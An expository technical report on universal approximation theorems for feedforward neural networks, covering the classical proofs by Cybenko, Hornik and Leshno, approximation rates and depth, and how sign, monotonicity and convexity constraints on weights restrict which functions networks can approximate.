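# Universal approximation by neural networks, and what sign, monotonicity and convexity constraints do to it

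## What a network computes and what it means to approximate a function

A feedforward neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers, passes them through layers of simple units and outputs a number. Universal approximation theorems show that, with enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. In the classical theorems, from the late 1980s and early 1990s, the multipliers inside the network can be positive or negative. Engineers sometimes restrict these signs to guarantee a useful property of the output, such as that a model of house prices never predicts a lower price for a larger house. The restriction also shrinks the set of functions that the networks can approximate, sometimes more than intended.

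### From one unit to a network

A unit receives numbers $x_1,\dots,x_d$, multiplies each by its own *weight*, adds a constant, the *bias*, and applies a fixed one-variable function $\sigma$, the *activation function*:

$$\sigma(w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b).$$

The expression inside the brackets, a weighted sum plus a constant, is an *affine* function of the inputs. For a unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias 1, the affine part equals 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 at the input (3, 4) and −3 at (0, 4). The activation function is then applied to these values. The most common choice today is ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which gives 3 and 0. The threshold activation, equal to 1 when $z\ge 0$ and to 0 otherwise, gives 1 and 0. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ is a smooth version of the threshold.

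None of these activations ever decreases, but they differ in where they level off. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, call an activation right-saturating if it approaches a finite value as $z$ goes to plus infinity, and left-saturating if it does as $z$ goes to minus infinity. The sigmoid and the threshold saturate on both sides, and ReLU saturates only on the left.

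A single unit with a threshold activation divides the plane along one straight line, so it cannot compute XOR, the logical function that equals 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) gives the standard solution, in which two units each receive both inputs, one computing OR and the other NAND ("not both"), and a third unit combines their outputs. The first two units form a *hidden layer*, a layer of units with an activation function between the input and the output.

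The smallest example worth keeping in mind has one input and two hidden ReLU units:

$$N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Both hidden units have input weight 1, and their biases are 0 and −1. The output is a weighted sum of the two units, with weights 1 and −1 and no activation. At $x=0.4$ the units produce 0.4 and 0, so $N=0.4$. At $x=3$ they produce 3 and 2, so $N=1$. The graph is a ramp that stays at zero up to $x=0$, rises in a straight line to height 1 at $x=1$, and is level from there on.

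Weights and biases affect this formula differently. Changing the second bias from −1 to −2 moves the upper corner of the ramp, which now levels off at height 2. Changing the second output weight from −1 to +1 turns the level stretch into a steeper climb, and no adjustment of the biases will bring the ramp back. Sign constraints in this field therefore apply to weights and leave biases free, as in the definition Mikulincer and Reichman (2022) give in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*. A rule that all weights be non-negative would allow the ramp's bias of −1 but not its output weight of −1. In everyday machine-learning usage, "weights" often includes the biases too, as Petersen and Zech note in their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), but below it refers only to multipliers.

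Larger networks repeat the pattern. Write $h_0=x$ for the input, and let each hidden layer act on the output of the one before:

$$h_\ell=\sigma(W_\ell h_{\ell-1}+b_\ell)\quad\text{for }\ell=1,\dots,L,\qquad N(x)=a\cdot h_L+c.$$

The matrix $W_\ell$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$, one row per unit, and the vector $b_\ell$ holds its biases. The function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. The output layer has weights $a$ and bias $c$. A layer's width is its number of units.

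In this report, the depth $L$ of a network is its number of hidden layers. Papers count layers differently, which causes confusion when comparing theorems. Mukherjee and Talukdar call a network with one hidden layer a "1-layer" network. Mikulincer and Reichman give it depth 2 because they count the output as a layer, and *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) calls it a "three-layer" network because it counts the input as well. "Four layers" can therefore mean three hidden layers, as it does for Mikulincer and Reichman, or two, as in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* by Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026). Sartor and colleagues use both "4 layers" and "3 hidden layers" for the same architecture in one paper.

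### Closeness, and what "universal" applies to

To compare a network $N$ with a target function $f$, fix a region $K$ of inputs and take the largest gap between the two anywhere on it:

$$\sup_{x\in K}|N(x)-f(x)|.$$

This is the *uniform error*. The supremum equals the maximum when both functions are continuous, but threshold networks have jumps, so their error may approach the supremum without reaching it. The region must be compact, which means closed and bounded, like the interval [0, 1] or a cube including its faces. Uniform error is a stricter standard than average error. A network that misses its target by 1 on an interval of length 0.001 and matches it everywhere else on [0, 1] has an average error of 0.001 but a uniform error of 1.

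The single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ matches the target $x^2$ on [0, 1] at both endpoints, and its uniform error is 1/4, reached at $x=\tfrac12$. The two-unit network $\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ matches the target at 0, ½ and 1, and its uniform error is 1/16. A network with $n$ units can match $x^2$ at $n+1$ evenly spaced points and join them with straight segments, which gives an error of $1/(4n^2)$, or 0.01 with five units. No network in this sequence has zero error, but for any tolerance above zero, some network in the sequence meets it.

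*Mathematical theory of deep learning* defines a universal approximator as a *set* of functions that, for every continuous target $f$, every compact region $K$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, contains a function approximating $f$ on $K$ with uniform error below $\varepsilon$. The network's size, weights and biases may therefore all depend on the target, the region and the tolerance.

Once training has fixed the weights and biases, a network is a single function with a definite error against any given target, so it makes no sense to call one trained network a universal approximator. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a neural network as a family of functions, one for each setting of the weights. The classical theorems concern a larger family, in which the number of hidden units can also grow without limit.

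The proof that Bandeira and colleagues present shows that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't give a way to find the weights or the number of units needed. Universal approximation theorems also don't establish whether a training algorithm would find that network or how well it would perform on new data. They guarantee nothing about the approximation outside $K$. For example, at $x=2$ the two-unit network above gives 2.5 where the target is 4, and the gap widens as $x$ increases.

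### Monotone functions

When a network has several inputs, we need an order on lists of numbers to say what it means for the input to rise. The usual choice is the *coordinatewise order*, in which $x\le y$ when $x_i\le y_i$ for every $i$. For example, (1, 2) ≤ (3, 2), but (2, 0) and (0, 2) are not comparable, because each is larger in one coordinate and smaller in the other. Similarly, a house with 120 square metres and two bedrooms is not comparable to one with 90 square metres and three bedrooms.

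A function $f$ is *monotone* if $x\le y$ implies $f(x)\le f(y)$. A monotone function may have flat stretches, so the ramp is monotone. So are $x_1+x_2$ and $\max(x_1,x_2)$. XOR is not, because raising the second input from 0 to 1 while the first is 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The product $x_1x_2$ is monotone if both inputs are restricted to non-negative values, but not if either may be negative. The definition does not restrict how $f$ orders incomparable points, so a monotone price model may rank the two houses either way. This freedom is a large part of what makes monotone functions of several variables harder to approximate than those of one.

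Sartor and colleagues define monotonicity one input at a time, requiring that the output not fall when $x_i$ rises and the other inputs stay fixed. On a box-shaped region the two definitions agree, because if $x\le y$, we can get from $x$ to $y$ by raising one coordinate at a time, as from (1, 2) to (3, 2) to (3, 5), and the function does not fall at any step. They consider only non-decreasing functions, without loss of generality, because reversing the sign of an input turns a decreasing dependence into an increasing one. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) apply the order to outputs as well, calling a map with several outputs monotone if $x\le y$ implies $f(x)\le f(y)$ in every coordinate. This definition suits hidden layers, whose output is a vector.

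A network with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations always computes a monotone function. The converse is false, since the ramp is monotone although one of its weights is −1. "Monotone" also has another meaning in this literature. As *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out, "monotone operator" networks satisfy a condition that makes certain fixed-point computations stable and has nothing to do with the order of inputs and outputs.

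### Convex and piecewise linear functions

A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points of its graph lies on or above the graph. In symbols, for all $x$, $y$ and all $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y)\le\lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(y).$$

At the midpoint between 0 and 1, $x^2$ is 0.25 and the line is at 0.5, as convexity requires. At the same point $\sqrt{x}$ is about 0.71, which is above the line, so $\sqrt{x}$ is not convex. It is monotone, however, so monotonicity does not imply convexity. Nor does convexity imply monotonicity, since $x^2$ is convex on [−1, 1] but not monotone there. ReLU is both monotone and convex. The ramp is monotone but not convex, because at the midpoint between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the ramp is 1 and the line is at 0.5.

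ReLU networks compute functions of a particular kind. A *continuous piecewise linear* function is a continuous function for which one can divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions so that the function is affine on each. The ramp has three such pieces and $|x|$ has two. It is easy to see why a ReLU network always yields one: weighted sums of piecewise linear functions are piecewise linear, and cutting one off at zero only adds more boundaries. The converse also holds, as Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, recall: some ReLU network computes every continuous piecewise linear function exactly. Their small example is the maximum of two numbers,

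$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

At (3, 5) this gives 3 + 2 = 5, and at (5, 3) it gives 5 + 0. (The lone $x_1$ takes two more units, since $x_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$.)

Computing a function exactly is harder than approximating it. ReLU networks can approximate $x^2$ on an interval as closely as one likes, but none can equal it, because their graphs have only straight pieces. The difference matters even for piecewise linear targets. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can approximate the maximum of three numbers to any tolerance on a bounded region, but it can never compute that maximum exactly. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) deals only with exact computation over the entire input space.

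### Two questions about a constrained family

*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) treats monotonicity and convexity as *shape constraints*, conditions that must hold everywhere on the region and not just at the data points. Ordinary training does not guarantee them. In one of the paper's tests, networks had to learn a monotone function from 100 noisy observations of a curve that rises except for a stretch in the middle, where it falls slightly. Plain networks violated monotonicity in all 100 training runs, on average at 24% of the points checked. A penalty on negative slopes made the violations tiny but removed them completely in only 2 runs. Networks that were monotone by construction had no violations.

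Building the constraint into the network changes which functions it can approximate. One can ask whether the constrained family still approximates every continuous function, or whether it approximates every function *that satisfies the constraint*. If it does approximate all of those functions, it is universal for that class.

Monotone networks cannot approximate every continuous function. The target $-x$ falls by 1 over [0, 1], but a monotone network $N$ never decreases. Its errors at the two endpoints therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them must be at least ½, however many units the network has.

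The classical theorems do not settle whether a constrained family of networks is universal for the class of monotone functions. They supply a network close to any monotone target, but that network need not be monotone. For example, on [0, 1] the function $0.01\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-0.02\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ stays within 0.005 of the constant 0, which is monotone, but it rises and then falls. Universality requires a good approximation from inside the constrained family, which must be proved separately.

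A constrained family of networks can fail to approximate some continuous functions and still approximate every continuous function that satisfies the constraint arbitrarily well. *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (2026) considers networks forced to take prescribed values at finitely many points. If a target function differs from the prescribed value by 1 at one of those points, every such network has a maximum error of at least 1. The paper proves that these networks can still approximate any continuous function that takes the prescribed values.

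Constraining the signs of a network's weights can limit which functions it can approximate, depending on the activation. Mikulincer and Reichman found that networks with non-negative weights and threshold units can approximate every continuous monotone function on the unit cube. With ReLU units they cannot, at any size or depth, because every function they compute is convex.

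## Why networks with unrestricted weights can approximate any continuous function

If output weights may have either sign, the graph of a ReLU network can bend downwards as well as upwards. Take the target $f(x)=4x(1-x)$ on [0, 1], an arch that climbs from 0 to height 1 at $x=\tfrac12$ and comes back down to 0. Monotone networks miss it by at least ½, for the same reason that they miss $-x$. Four ReLU units with unrestricted weights do much better:

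$$N(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.25)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.75).$$

Up to $x=0.25$ only the unit with output weight 3 is active, so the network has slope 3. The other three units switch on at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and each lowers the slope by 2, so the four pieces have slopes 3, 1, −1 and −3. At 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 the network equals 0, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0, matching the target. Between these points the target lies above the network, and the gap is widest at the midpoint of each piece. At $x=0.125$ the target is 0.4375 and the network is 0.375, so the uniform error is 1/16.

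The same recipe works for any continuous $f$ on [0, 1]. We divide the interval into $n$ equal pieces and join the values of $f$ at the division points with straight segments. The output bias is $f(0)$, the output weight of the unit that starts at 0 is the slope of the first segment, and every other output weight is the change in slope at the point where its unit switches on. Because $f$ is continuous on a closed interval, for large enough $n$ it varies by less than $\varepsilon$ within each piece. The segment on a piece runs between two values that $f$ takes there, so it stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$. For the arch, $n$ pieces give an error of $1/n^2$, so ten units give an error of 0.01.

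Threshold units produce a staircase instead. Mukherjee and Talukdar place them at evenly spaced points $t_j$ and give each the output weight $f(t_j)-f(t_{j-1})$, the change in $f$ since the previous point. If the slope of $f$ is at most $C$ in absolute value, $C/\varepsilon$ units (rounded up) are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. The arch has a maximum slope of 4, so 64 units are enough for an error of 1/16.

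The staircase construction uses negative output weights where the target falls, whereas the ReLU network uses them where the target's slope decreases. A curve like $\sqrt{x}$, which rises but flattens, therefore needs no negative weights in a staircase but needs them at almost every unit of a ReLU network.

### The classical theorems

With several inputs there is no simple list of points to join, and the proofs need other tools. The classical theorems all concern networks with one hidden layer and a linear output,

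$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

where $w_j\cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the inputs to unit $j$. The number of units $m$, the weights and the biases are all free. The theorems differ mainly in which activations $\sigma$ they allow.

*Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) assumes that the activation $\sigma$ is continuous and *sigmoidal*, meaning that $\sigma(t)$ tends to 1 as $t\to+\infty$ and to 0 as $t\to-\infty$. It proves that for every continuous $f$ on the unit cube and every $\varepsilon>0$, some network $G$ satisfies $|G(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ at every point $x$ of the cube. The activation need not be increasing.

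*On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks* (Funahashi, 1989) proves the same conclusion on any compact region, but requires the activation to be increasing as well as continuous, bounded and non-constant. It also extends the result to maps with several outputs and to networks with any fixed number of hidden layers.

Neither theorem covers the threshold activation, because it is discontinuous. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proves a theorem that does. It applies to *squashing functions*, which are non-decreasing functions, continuous or not, with limits 0 and 1. Networks with any squashing activation can approximate every continuous function uniformly on every compact region. The paper also extends the result to Borel measurable functions, which include many discontinuous functions and practically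 every function used in practice. For any such function, any probability distribution over the inputs and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some network is within $\varepsilon$ of the function except on a set of inputs with probability below $\varepsilon$.

ReLU is not a squashing function, since it has no upper limit, but the ramp $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ from the previous section is one. Hornik and colleagues list the ramp among their examples of squashing functions. Replacing each ramp unit with two ReLU units that have opposite output weights turns a ramp network into a ReLU network, so ReLU networks are universal too.

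Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, found the exact condition. Suppose that $\sigma$ is bounded on every bounded interval and that the closure of its set of discontinuities has measure zero, as it does for every activation in common use. Then networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function uniformly on every compact region if and only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial. (An activation that differs from a polynomial only on a set of measure zero counts as a polynomial here.)

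Polynomial activations fail because extra units cannot raise the network's degree. If $\sigma$ has degree $k$, then $G$ is a polynomial of degree at most $k$, however many units it has. With $\sigma(z)=z^2$, for example, every network computes a polynomial of degree at most 2. The best such approximation to $x^3$ on [−1, 1] is $\tfrac34x$, which has a maximum error of ¼. Proving that every other activation works takes more effort.

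### Cybenko's proof by contradiction

Let $S$ be the set of functions on the cube that networks with a fixed continuous sigmoidal activation $\sigma$ can compute. The sum of two such networks is a network containing the units of both, and any multiple of a network, including a negative one, is also a network. So $S$ is a *subspace* of the space of continuous functions.

Suppose that some continuous function cannot be approximated by functions in $S$. Then, by the Hahn–Banach theorem from functional analysis, there is a *linear functional* $L$, a continuous linear rule that assigns a number to each function, which is zero on all of $S$ but not zero everywhere. For example, in ordinary space, if a point lies off a plane through the origin, the signed distance from the plane is zero at every point of the plane and nonzero at that point.

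A small case shows how such a functional works. Replace $S$ by the affine functions on [0, 1], and let

$$L(h)=h(0)-2h(\tfrac12)+h(1).$$

$L$ is zero for every affine function and −2 for the arch $4x(1-x)$. If two functions differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere, their values under $L$ differ by at most $4\delta$. So every affine function differs from the arch by at least ½ at some point.

Cybenko's aim is to rule out any such functional for $S$. By the Riesz representation theorem, every candidate has the form

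$$L(h)=\int h(x)\,d\mu(x),$$

where $\mu$ is a *signed measure*, a distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube. In the small case, $\mu$ puts mass 1 at 0, −2 at ½ and 1 at 1. A single unit is itself a network, so $L$ is zero on it:

$$\int\sigma(w\cdot x+b)\,d\mu(x)=0\quad\text{for all }w\text{ and }b.$$

Cybenko calls $\sigma$ *discriminatory* if only the zero measure satisfies all these equations. For a discriminatory activation, $\mu=0$, so $L$ is zero everywhere. This contradicts the choice of $L$, so $S$ must come arbitrarily close to every continuous function.

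What remains is to show that a continuous sigmoidal activation is discriminatory. Make a unit steeper and steeper by considering $\sigma(\lambda(w\cdot x+b)+\varphi)$ as $\lambda$ grows. On the side of the boundary where $w\cdot x+b>0$ this tends to 1, on the opposite side it tends to 0, and on the boundary itself it stays at $\sigma(\varphi)$. Since the integral is zero for every $\lambda$, it is zero in the limit:

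$$\mu(\text{half-space})+\sigma(\varphi)\,\mu(\text{boundary})=0.$$

Letting $\varphi\to-\infty$ makes $\sigma(\varphi)$ vanish, so the half-space has measure zero. Letting $\varphi\to+\infty$ then shows that the boundary has measure zero as well.

This would finish the proof if $\mu$ were a positive measure, but the positive and negative parts of a signed measure might cancel in every half-space. Half-spaces with the same $w$ differ by slabs, so slabs also have measure zero, and the integral of any staircase function of $w\cdot x$ against $\mu$ is zero. Staircase functions approximate $\cos(w\cdot x)$ and $\sin(w\cdot x)$ uniformly on the cube, so the integrals of these are zero too. These integrals, over all $w$, give the Fourier transform of $\mu$. Only the zero measure has a Fourier transform that is zero everywhere, so $\mu = 0$.

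The proof first needs $S$ to be a subspace, which requires output weights of both signs. If all output weights must be non-negative, the networks form a cone, so they can be added and multiplied by non-negative numbers but not subtracted. For a cone, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives only a functional that is *at most* zero on every network and positive on the missed target. The equations for $\mu$ become inequalities, which non-zero measures can satisfy. For example, with one input, the functional $L(h)=h(0)-h(1)$ is at most zero on every unit that has a non-negative input weight and a non-decreasing activation. The proof then reaches no contradiction, because non-negative combinations of such units can never produce a decreasing function.

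Some activations make negative output weights unnecessary. The sigmoid satisfies $-\sigma(z)=\sigma(-z)-1$, so one can make a negative output weight positive by negating the unit's input weights and bias and lowering the output bias. A sigmoid network with one hidden layer therefore stays universal if only its output weights must be non-negative. This does not work for ReLU, because non-negative combinations of ReLU units are convex whatever the input weights.

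### Building powers of x by subtraction

Cybenko's argument does not show what the approximating network looks like. Leshno and colleagues argue more concretely by building the powers $x, x^2, x^3,\dots$ out of units and then using Weierstrass's theorem that polynomials approximate every continuous function on a closed interval.

Assume for now that $\sigma$ has derivatives of every order, and take one input. Two units with slightly different input weights give the network

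$$\frac{\sigma((w+h)x+\theta)-\sigma(wx+\theta)}{h},$$

with output weights $1/h$ and $-1/h$. As $h$ shrinks, this approaches the derivative with respect to $w$, which is $x\,\sigma'(wx+\theta)$. At $w=0$ that is $x$ times the constant $\sigma'(\theta)$. Differencing $k$ times in the same way gives $x^k\sigma^{(k)}(\theta)$, where $\sigma^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th derivative. If $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, no derivative of it vanishes everywhere, so for each $k$ there is a bias $\theta$ with $\sigma^{(k)}(\theta)\ne0$. Dividing by that constant leaves $x^k$.

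For a numerical example, take *softplus*, $\sigma(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$, a smooth version of ReLU whose second derivative at 0 is ¼. Differencing twice gives

$$x^2\approx\frac{4}{h^2}\bigl[\sigma(2hx)-2\sigma(hx)+\sigma(0)\bigr].$$

The constant term with $\sigma(0)$ goes into the output bias, which leaves two units. With $h=0.1$, their output weights are 400 and −800, and the error on [0, 1] stays below 0.003. With $h=0.01$, the weights are 40,000 and −80,000, and the error is about a hundred times smaller. Two softplus units can therefore approximate $x^2$ to any accuracy, but only by subtracting ever larger quantities that nearly cancel.

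ReLU has a corner and the threshold a jump, so neither has the derivatives this argument uses. The remedy is to average many shifted copies of the activation, weighted by a smooth bump $\varphi$:

$$(\sigma*\varphi)(x)=\int\sigma(x-y)\,\varphi(y)\,dy.$$

Averaging shifted copies of $\sigma$ with weights given by a smooth function $\varphi$ produces a smooth function, which a finite sum of units with different biases approximates uniformly on an interval. Leshno and colleagues show that if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, then for some $\varphi$ the smoothed function is not a polynomial either, so the differencing argument applies to it. A suitable $\varphi$ can be non-negative, so only the differencing needs negative output weights.

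The last step passes from one input to many. A function of the form $g(a\cdot x)$, which varies only along the direction $a$, is called a *ridge function*. Sums of ridge functions approximate every continuous function on a compact region, and polynomials show why. The product of two inputs, for example, is a combination of squares of weighted sums:

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(x_1+x_2)^2-x_1^2-x_2^2\bigr].$$

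At (2, 3) this gives (25 − 4 − 9)/2 = 6. Similar identities hold for all products of powers, and hence for all polynomials in several variables. A sum of $k$ ridge functions can then approximate the target within $\varepsilon/2$, and units in the single variable $a\cdot x$ can approximate each ridge function within $\varepsilon/(2k)$. Each such unit is an ordinary unit whose input weights are a multiple of $a$.

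This construction needs no negative input weights. Differencing at $w=0$ uses input weights $0,h,2h,\dots$, and the product identity uses only the directions (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Leshno and colleagues prove that a set of directions is enough exactly when no non-zero homogeneous polynomial (one whose terms all have the same degree) vanishes on the whole set. The directions with non-negative entries meet that condition. A network with one hidden layer therefore remains universal if only its *input* weights must be non-negative, but its output weights then have to do the subtraction.

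Funahashi's proof also subtracts one sigmoid from another. It starts from an integral formula that requires an activation with a finite total area under its graph, which a sigmoid does not have. Funahashi therefore uses the difference $\sigma(x+\alpha)-\sigma(x-\alpha)$, a bump made of two units with output weights 1 and −1.

### Training, weight size and behaviour outside the region

Cybenko's theorem holds only if nothing limits the number of units or the size of the weights. The softplus example shows how large the weights can become, and for higher powers $k$ they grow faster, like $1/h^k$. Such a network exists mathematically, but rounding errors would overwhelm its output long before the tolerance became very small.

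Hornik and colleagues concluded that if a network fails in an application, the reason must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. This is correct, but it leaves out how likely inadequate learning is. None of the four proofs involves a training algorithm. Cybenko's proof introduces a separating functional only to derive a contradiction, and the differencing construction can be carried out only if the target is already known.

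Van Nuland (2024) points out in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* that the classical theorems do not rule out errors that grow exponentially with the size of the input outside the region they cover. With ordinary activations, no sequence of networks approximates $\sin x$ or $e^x$ uniformly on the whole real line.

Networks with one hidden layer can uniformly approximate, over the whole input space, any continuous function that tends to zero in every direction. This holds for any continuous non-linear activation that approaches a straight line at each end, such as ReLU or the sigmoid. Van Nuland also found that, with two or more inputs and a sigmoidal activation, some networks with two hidden layers cannot be approximated arbitrarily well on an unbounded region by networks with one. On a compact region, one hidden layer is enough.

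### How many units it takes

The 1989 theorems give no estimate of how many units a network needs. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms" because of the *curse of dimensionality*. Bandeira and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of spacing 0.01, which has 100 points on a unit interval and $10^{10}$ in a five-dimensional unit cube. A network that treats each cell of the five-dimensional grid separately needs on the order of $10^{10}$ units.

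Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a large class of targets that escape this growth. The condition concerns the Fourier representation of the target, which writes $f$ as a combination of waves $e^{i w\cdot x}$ with amplitudes $\tilde f(w)$. The quantity

$$C_f=\int\|w\|\,|\tilde f(w)|\,dw$$

must be finite, so that rapid oscillations contribute little. Then, for any probability distribution $\mu$ on a ball of radius $r$, there is a network $F_m$ with $m+1$ sigmoidal units such that

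$$\int(F_m(x)-f(x))^2\,d\mu(x)\le\frac{4r^2C_f^2}{m}.$$

The exponent of $m$ does not depend on the number of inputs $d$. For the bell-shaped function $e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$, the amplitudes form a Gaussian density and $C_f$ is at most $\sqrt d$. With 100 inputs and $r=1$, the bound is $400/m$, so about 40,000 units are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01. A grid over the same 100 inputs with two points per axis would have $2^{100}$ points.

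The proof of the bound uses random sampling. The condition on $C_f$ allows $f$ to be written, up to a constant, as an average of infinitely many units with bounded output weights of either sign. If $m$ units are drawn at random from that average, the expected squared error of their mean falls like $1/m$, so some choice of $m$ units has a squared error no larger than the expected one. *An Integral Upper Bound for Neural Network Approximation* (2009) traces this argument to Maurey. Jones derived a slightly weaker estimate in 1992 with an algorithm that adds units step by step, and Barron refined that algorithm to recover Maurey's estimate.

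Barron's result has two limits. It bounds an average error, so a network that satisfies it may still have large errors on a small set of inputs. And $C_f$ may grow quickly with the number of input variables, in which case the error bound does too. The exponent can hardly be improved for the class as a whole. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that Makovoz sharpened the squared error to order $m^{-(d+1)/d}$ in 1996, which is essentially optimal and, for 100 input variables, equals $m^{-1.01}$.

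Adding units is not always an improvement when a network has to learn from data. *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* bounds the expected squared error of a network fitted to $N$ observations by terms of order

$$\frac{C_f^2}{n}+\frac{nd}{N}\log N,$$

where $n$ is the number of units. More units reduce the approximation error $C_f^2/n$ but raise the error from estimating their weights. The two balance when $n$ is of order $C_f\sqrt{N/(d\log N)}$.

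### Optimal rates for smooth functions

The exponential growth is unavoidable when the target is known only to be smooth. Let $s$ be a whole number that measures smoothness, and let the class contain the functions on $[0,1]^D$ whose derivatives up to order $s-1$ are at most 1 in size and whose derivatives of order $s-1$ change by no more than the distance between inputs. The shortest finite list that has a function within $\varepsilon$ of every member of the class has a length whose logarithm grows like $\varepsilon^{-D/s}$. Any method that approximates the whole class this closely, with neural networks or otherwise, needs at least that capacity. For $s=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, that is $10^{10}$ for ten inputs and $10^{20}$ for twenty.

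Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that ReLU networks reach this limit for every $s>0$ and every number of inputs. Networks with width of order $N$, depth of order $L$ and bounded weights and biases achieve a uniform error of order

$$(N^2L^2\log N)^{-s/D}.$$

No ReLU network of that size can do better over the whole class, even if its weights and biases can grow polynomially with the width. Earlier constructions either matched the rate for $s\le1$ with weights that grew exponentially in the depth, or missed it by logarithmic factors for smoother targets.

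The construction divides the cube into small cells and approximates the target on each cell by a Taylor polynomial of the target. Part of the network finds the cell that contains the input, another part looks up the polynomial's coefficients, and the rest evaluates the polynomial. The network stores the coefficients as digits in its weights and biases, but storing each coefficient separately takes too many digits. Neighbouring coefficients of a smooth function follow a regular pattern, so Nagler's network stores only their higher-order differences, one digit each, and rebuilds the coefficients from those.

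For a given number of weights, this formula gives deeper networks a smaller error. A network with width $N$ and depth $L$ has about $N^2L$ weights, but its error depends on $N^2L^2$. A network with width 100,000 and a handful of layers needs around $10^{10}$ weights to make $N^2L^2$ equal to $10^{10}$, while one with width 1,000 and depth 100 needs around $10^8$. If the width is fixed and not too small, the error shrinks like $L^{-2s/D}$ as layers are added.

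A simple example shows where the advantage of depth comes from. The tent function rises from 0 to 1 on [0, ½] and falls back to 0 on [½, 1], and three ReLU units in two hidden layers compute it:

$$\tau(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)\bigr).$$

Feeding the output into another copy doubles the number of peaks. Twenty copies in a row, with 60 units in all, produce 524,288 peaks. A network with one hidden layer gains at most one new corner per unit, so it needs more than a million units to produce the same graph. Telgarsky proved in 2016 that approximating the graph instead of matching it exactly does not reduce the required size much. In the version that Mukherjee and Talukdar give, a ReLU network with about $3k^3$ units computes a function that differs by at least 1/64 on average from that of every ReLU network with at most $k$ hidden layers and $2^k$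 units. Without the negative weight −4, the tent would not come down again and there would be no peaks to multiply.

Smooth activations can partly replace the depth that ReLU networks need. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, proved that networks with sigmoid, GELU or similar smooth activations reach an error of order $P^{-s/d}$ with $P$ weights and biases and $d$ inputs. For every $s$, they need only five or six hidden layers, depending on how the error is measured. ReLU networks of fixed depth cannot reach this rate for every $s$. For example, $x^2$ is infinitely differentiable, but a network with one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units approximates it with an error no better than order $1/n^2$, because the network's output is made of straight pieces. Nagler's theorem is consistent with this limit, since the constant that multiplies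 $L$ in the depth depends on $s$.

Results from the 1990s had already given optimal rates for smooth activations with a single hidden layer, but with extremely large weights, as in the softplus example. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, the weights grow only like a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Smaller weights help with learning because a family of networks with enormous weights contains too many different functions to identify the right one from limited data.

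Nagler also derives a learning guarantee from the approximation rate. With $n$ noisy observations of a target in the smoothness class, a ReLU network of suitable size reaches an expected squared error of order $n^{-2s/(2s+D)}$, the best rate any statistical method can achieve. The theorem assumes that the network fits the training data almost as well as the best network of its size.

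## Limits on activation, width and bias that destroy universality

The classical theorems assume a non-polynomial activation, a free bias at every unit and as many units per layer as the target requires. Dropping any one of these assumptions can destroy universality, even when the weights may take either sign.

### Polynomial activations

A network with one hidden layer and a polynomial activation of degree $k$ can compute only polynomials of degree at most $k$. Each further hidden layer multiplies this limit by $k$, so the limit for $L$ hidden layers is $k^L$. For example, three hidden layers with $\sigma(z)=z^2$ can reach degree 8.

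If a target function alternates between +1 and −1 at ten successive points of an interval, any polynomial that approximates it with a uniform error below 1 must have the target's sign at each point, so it must cross zero at least nine times. A network with three hidden layers of squaring units computes a polynomial of degree at most 8, which has at most eight roots unless it is zero everywhere. Every such network therefore has a uniform error of at least 1 on a zigzag between these points, which is no better than the constant 0.

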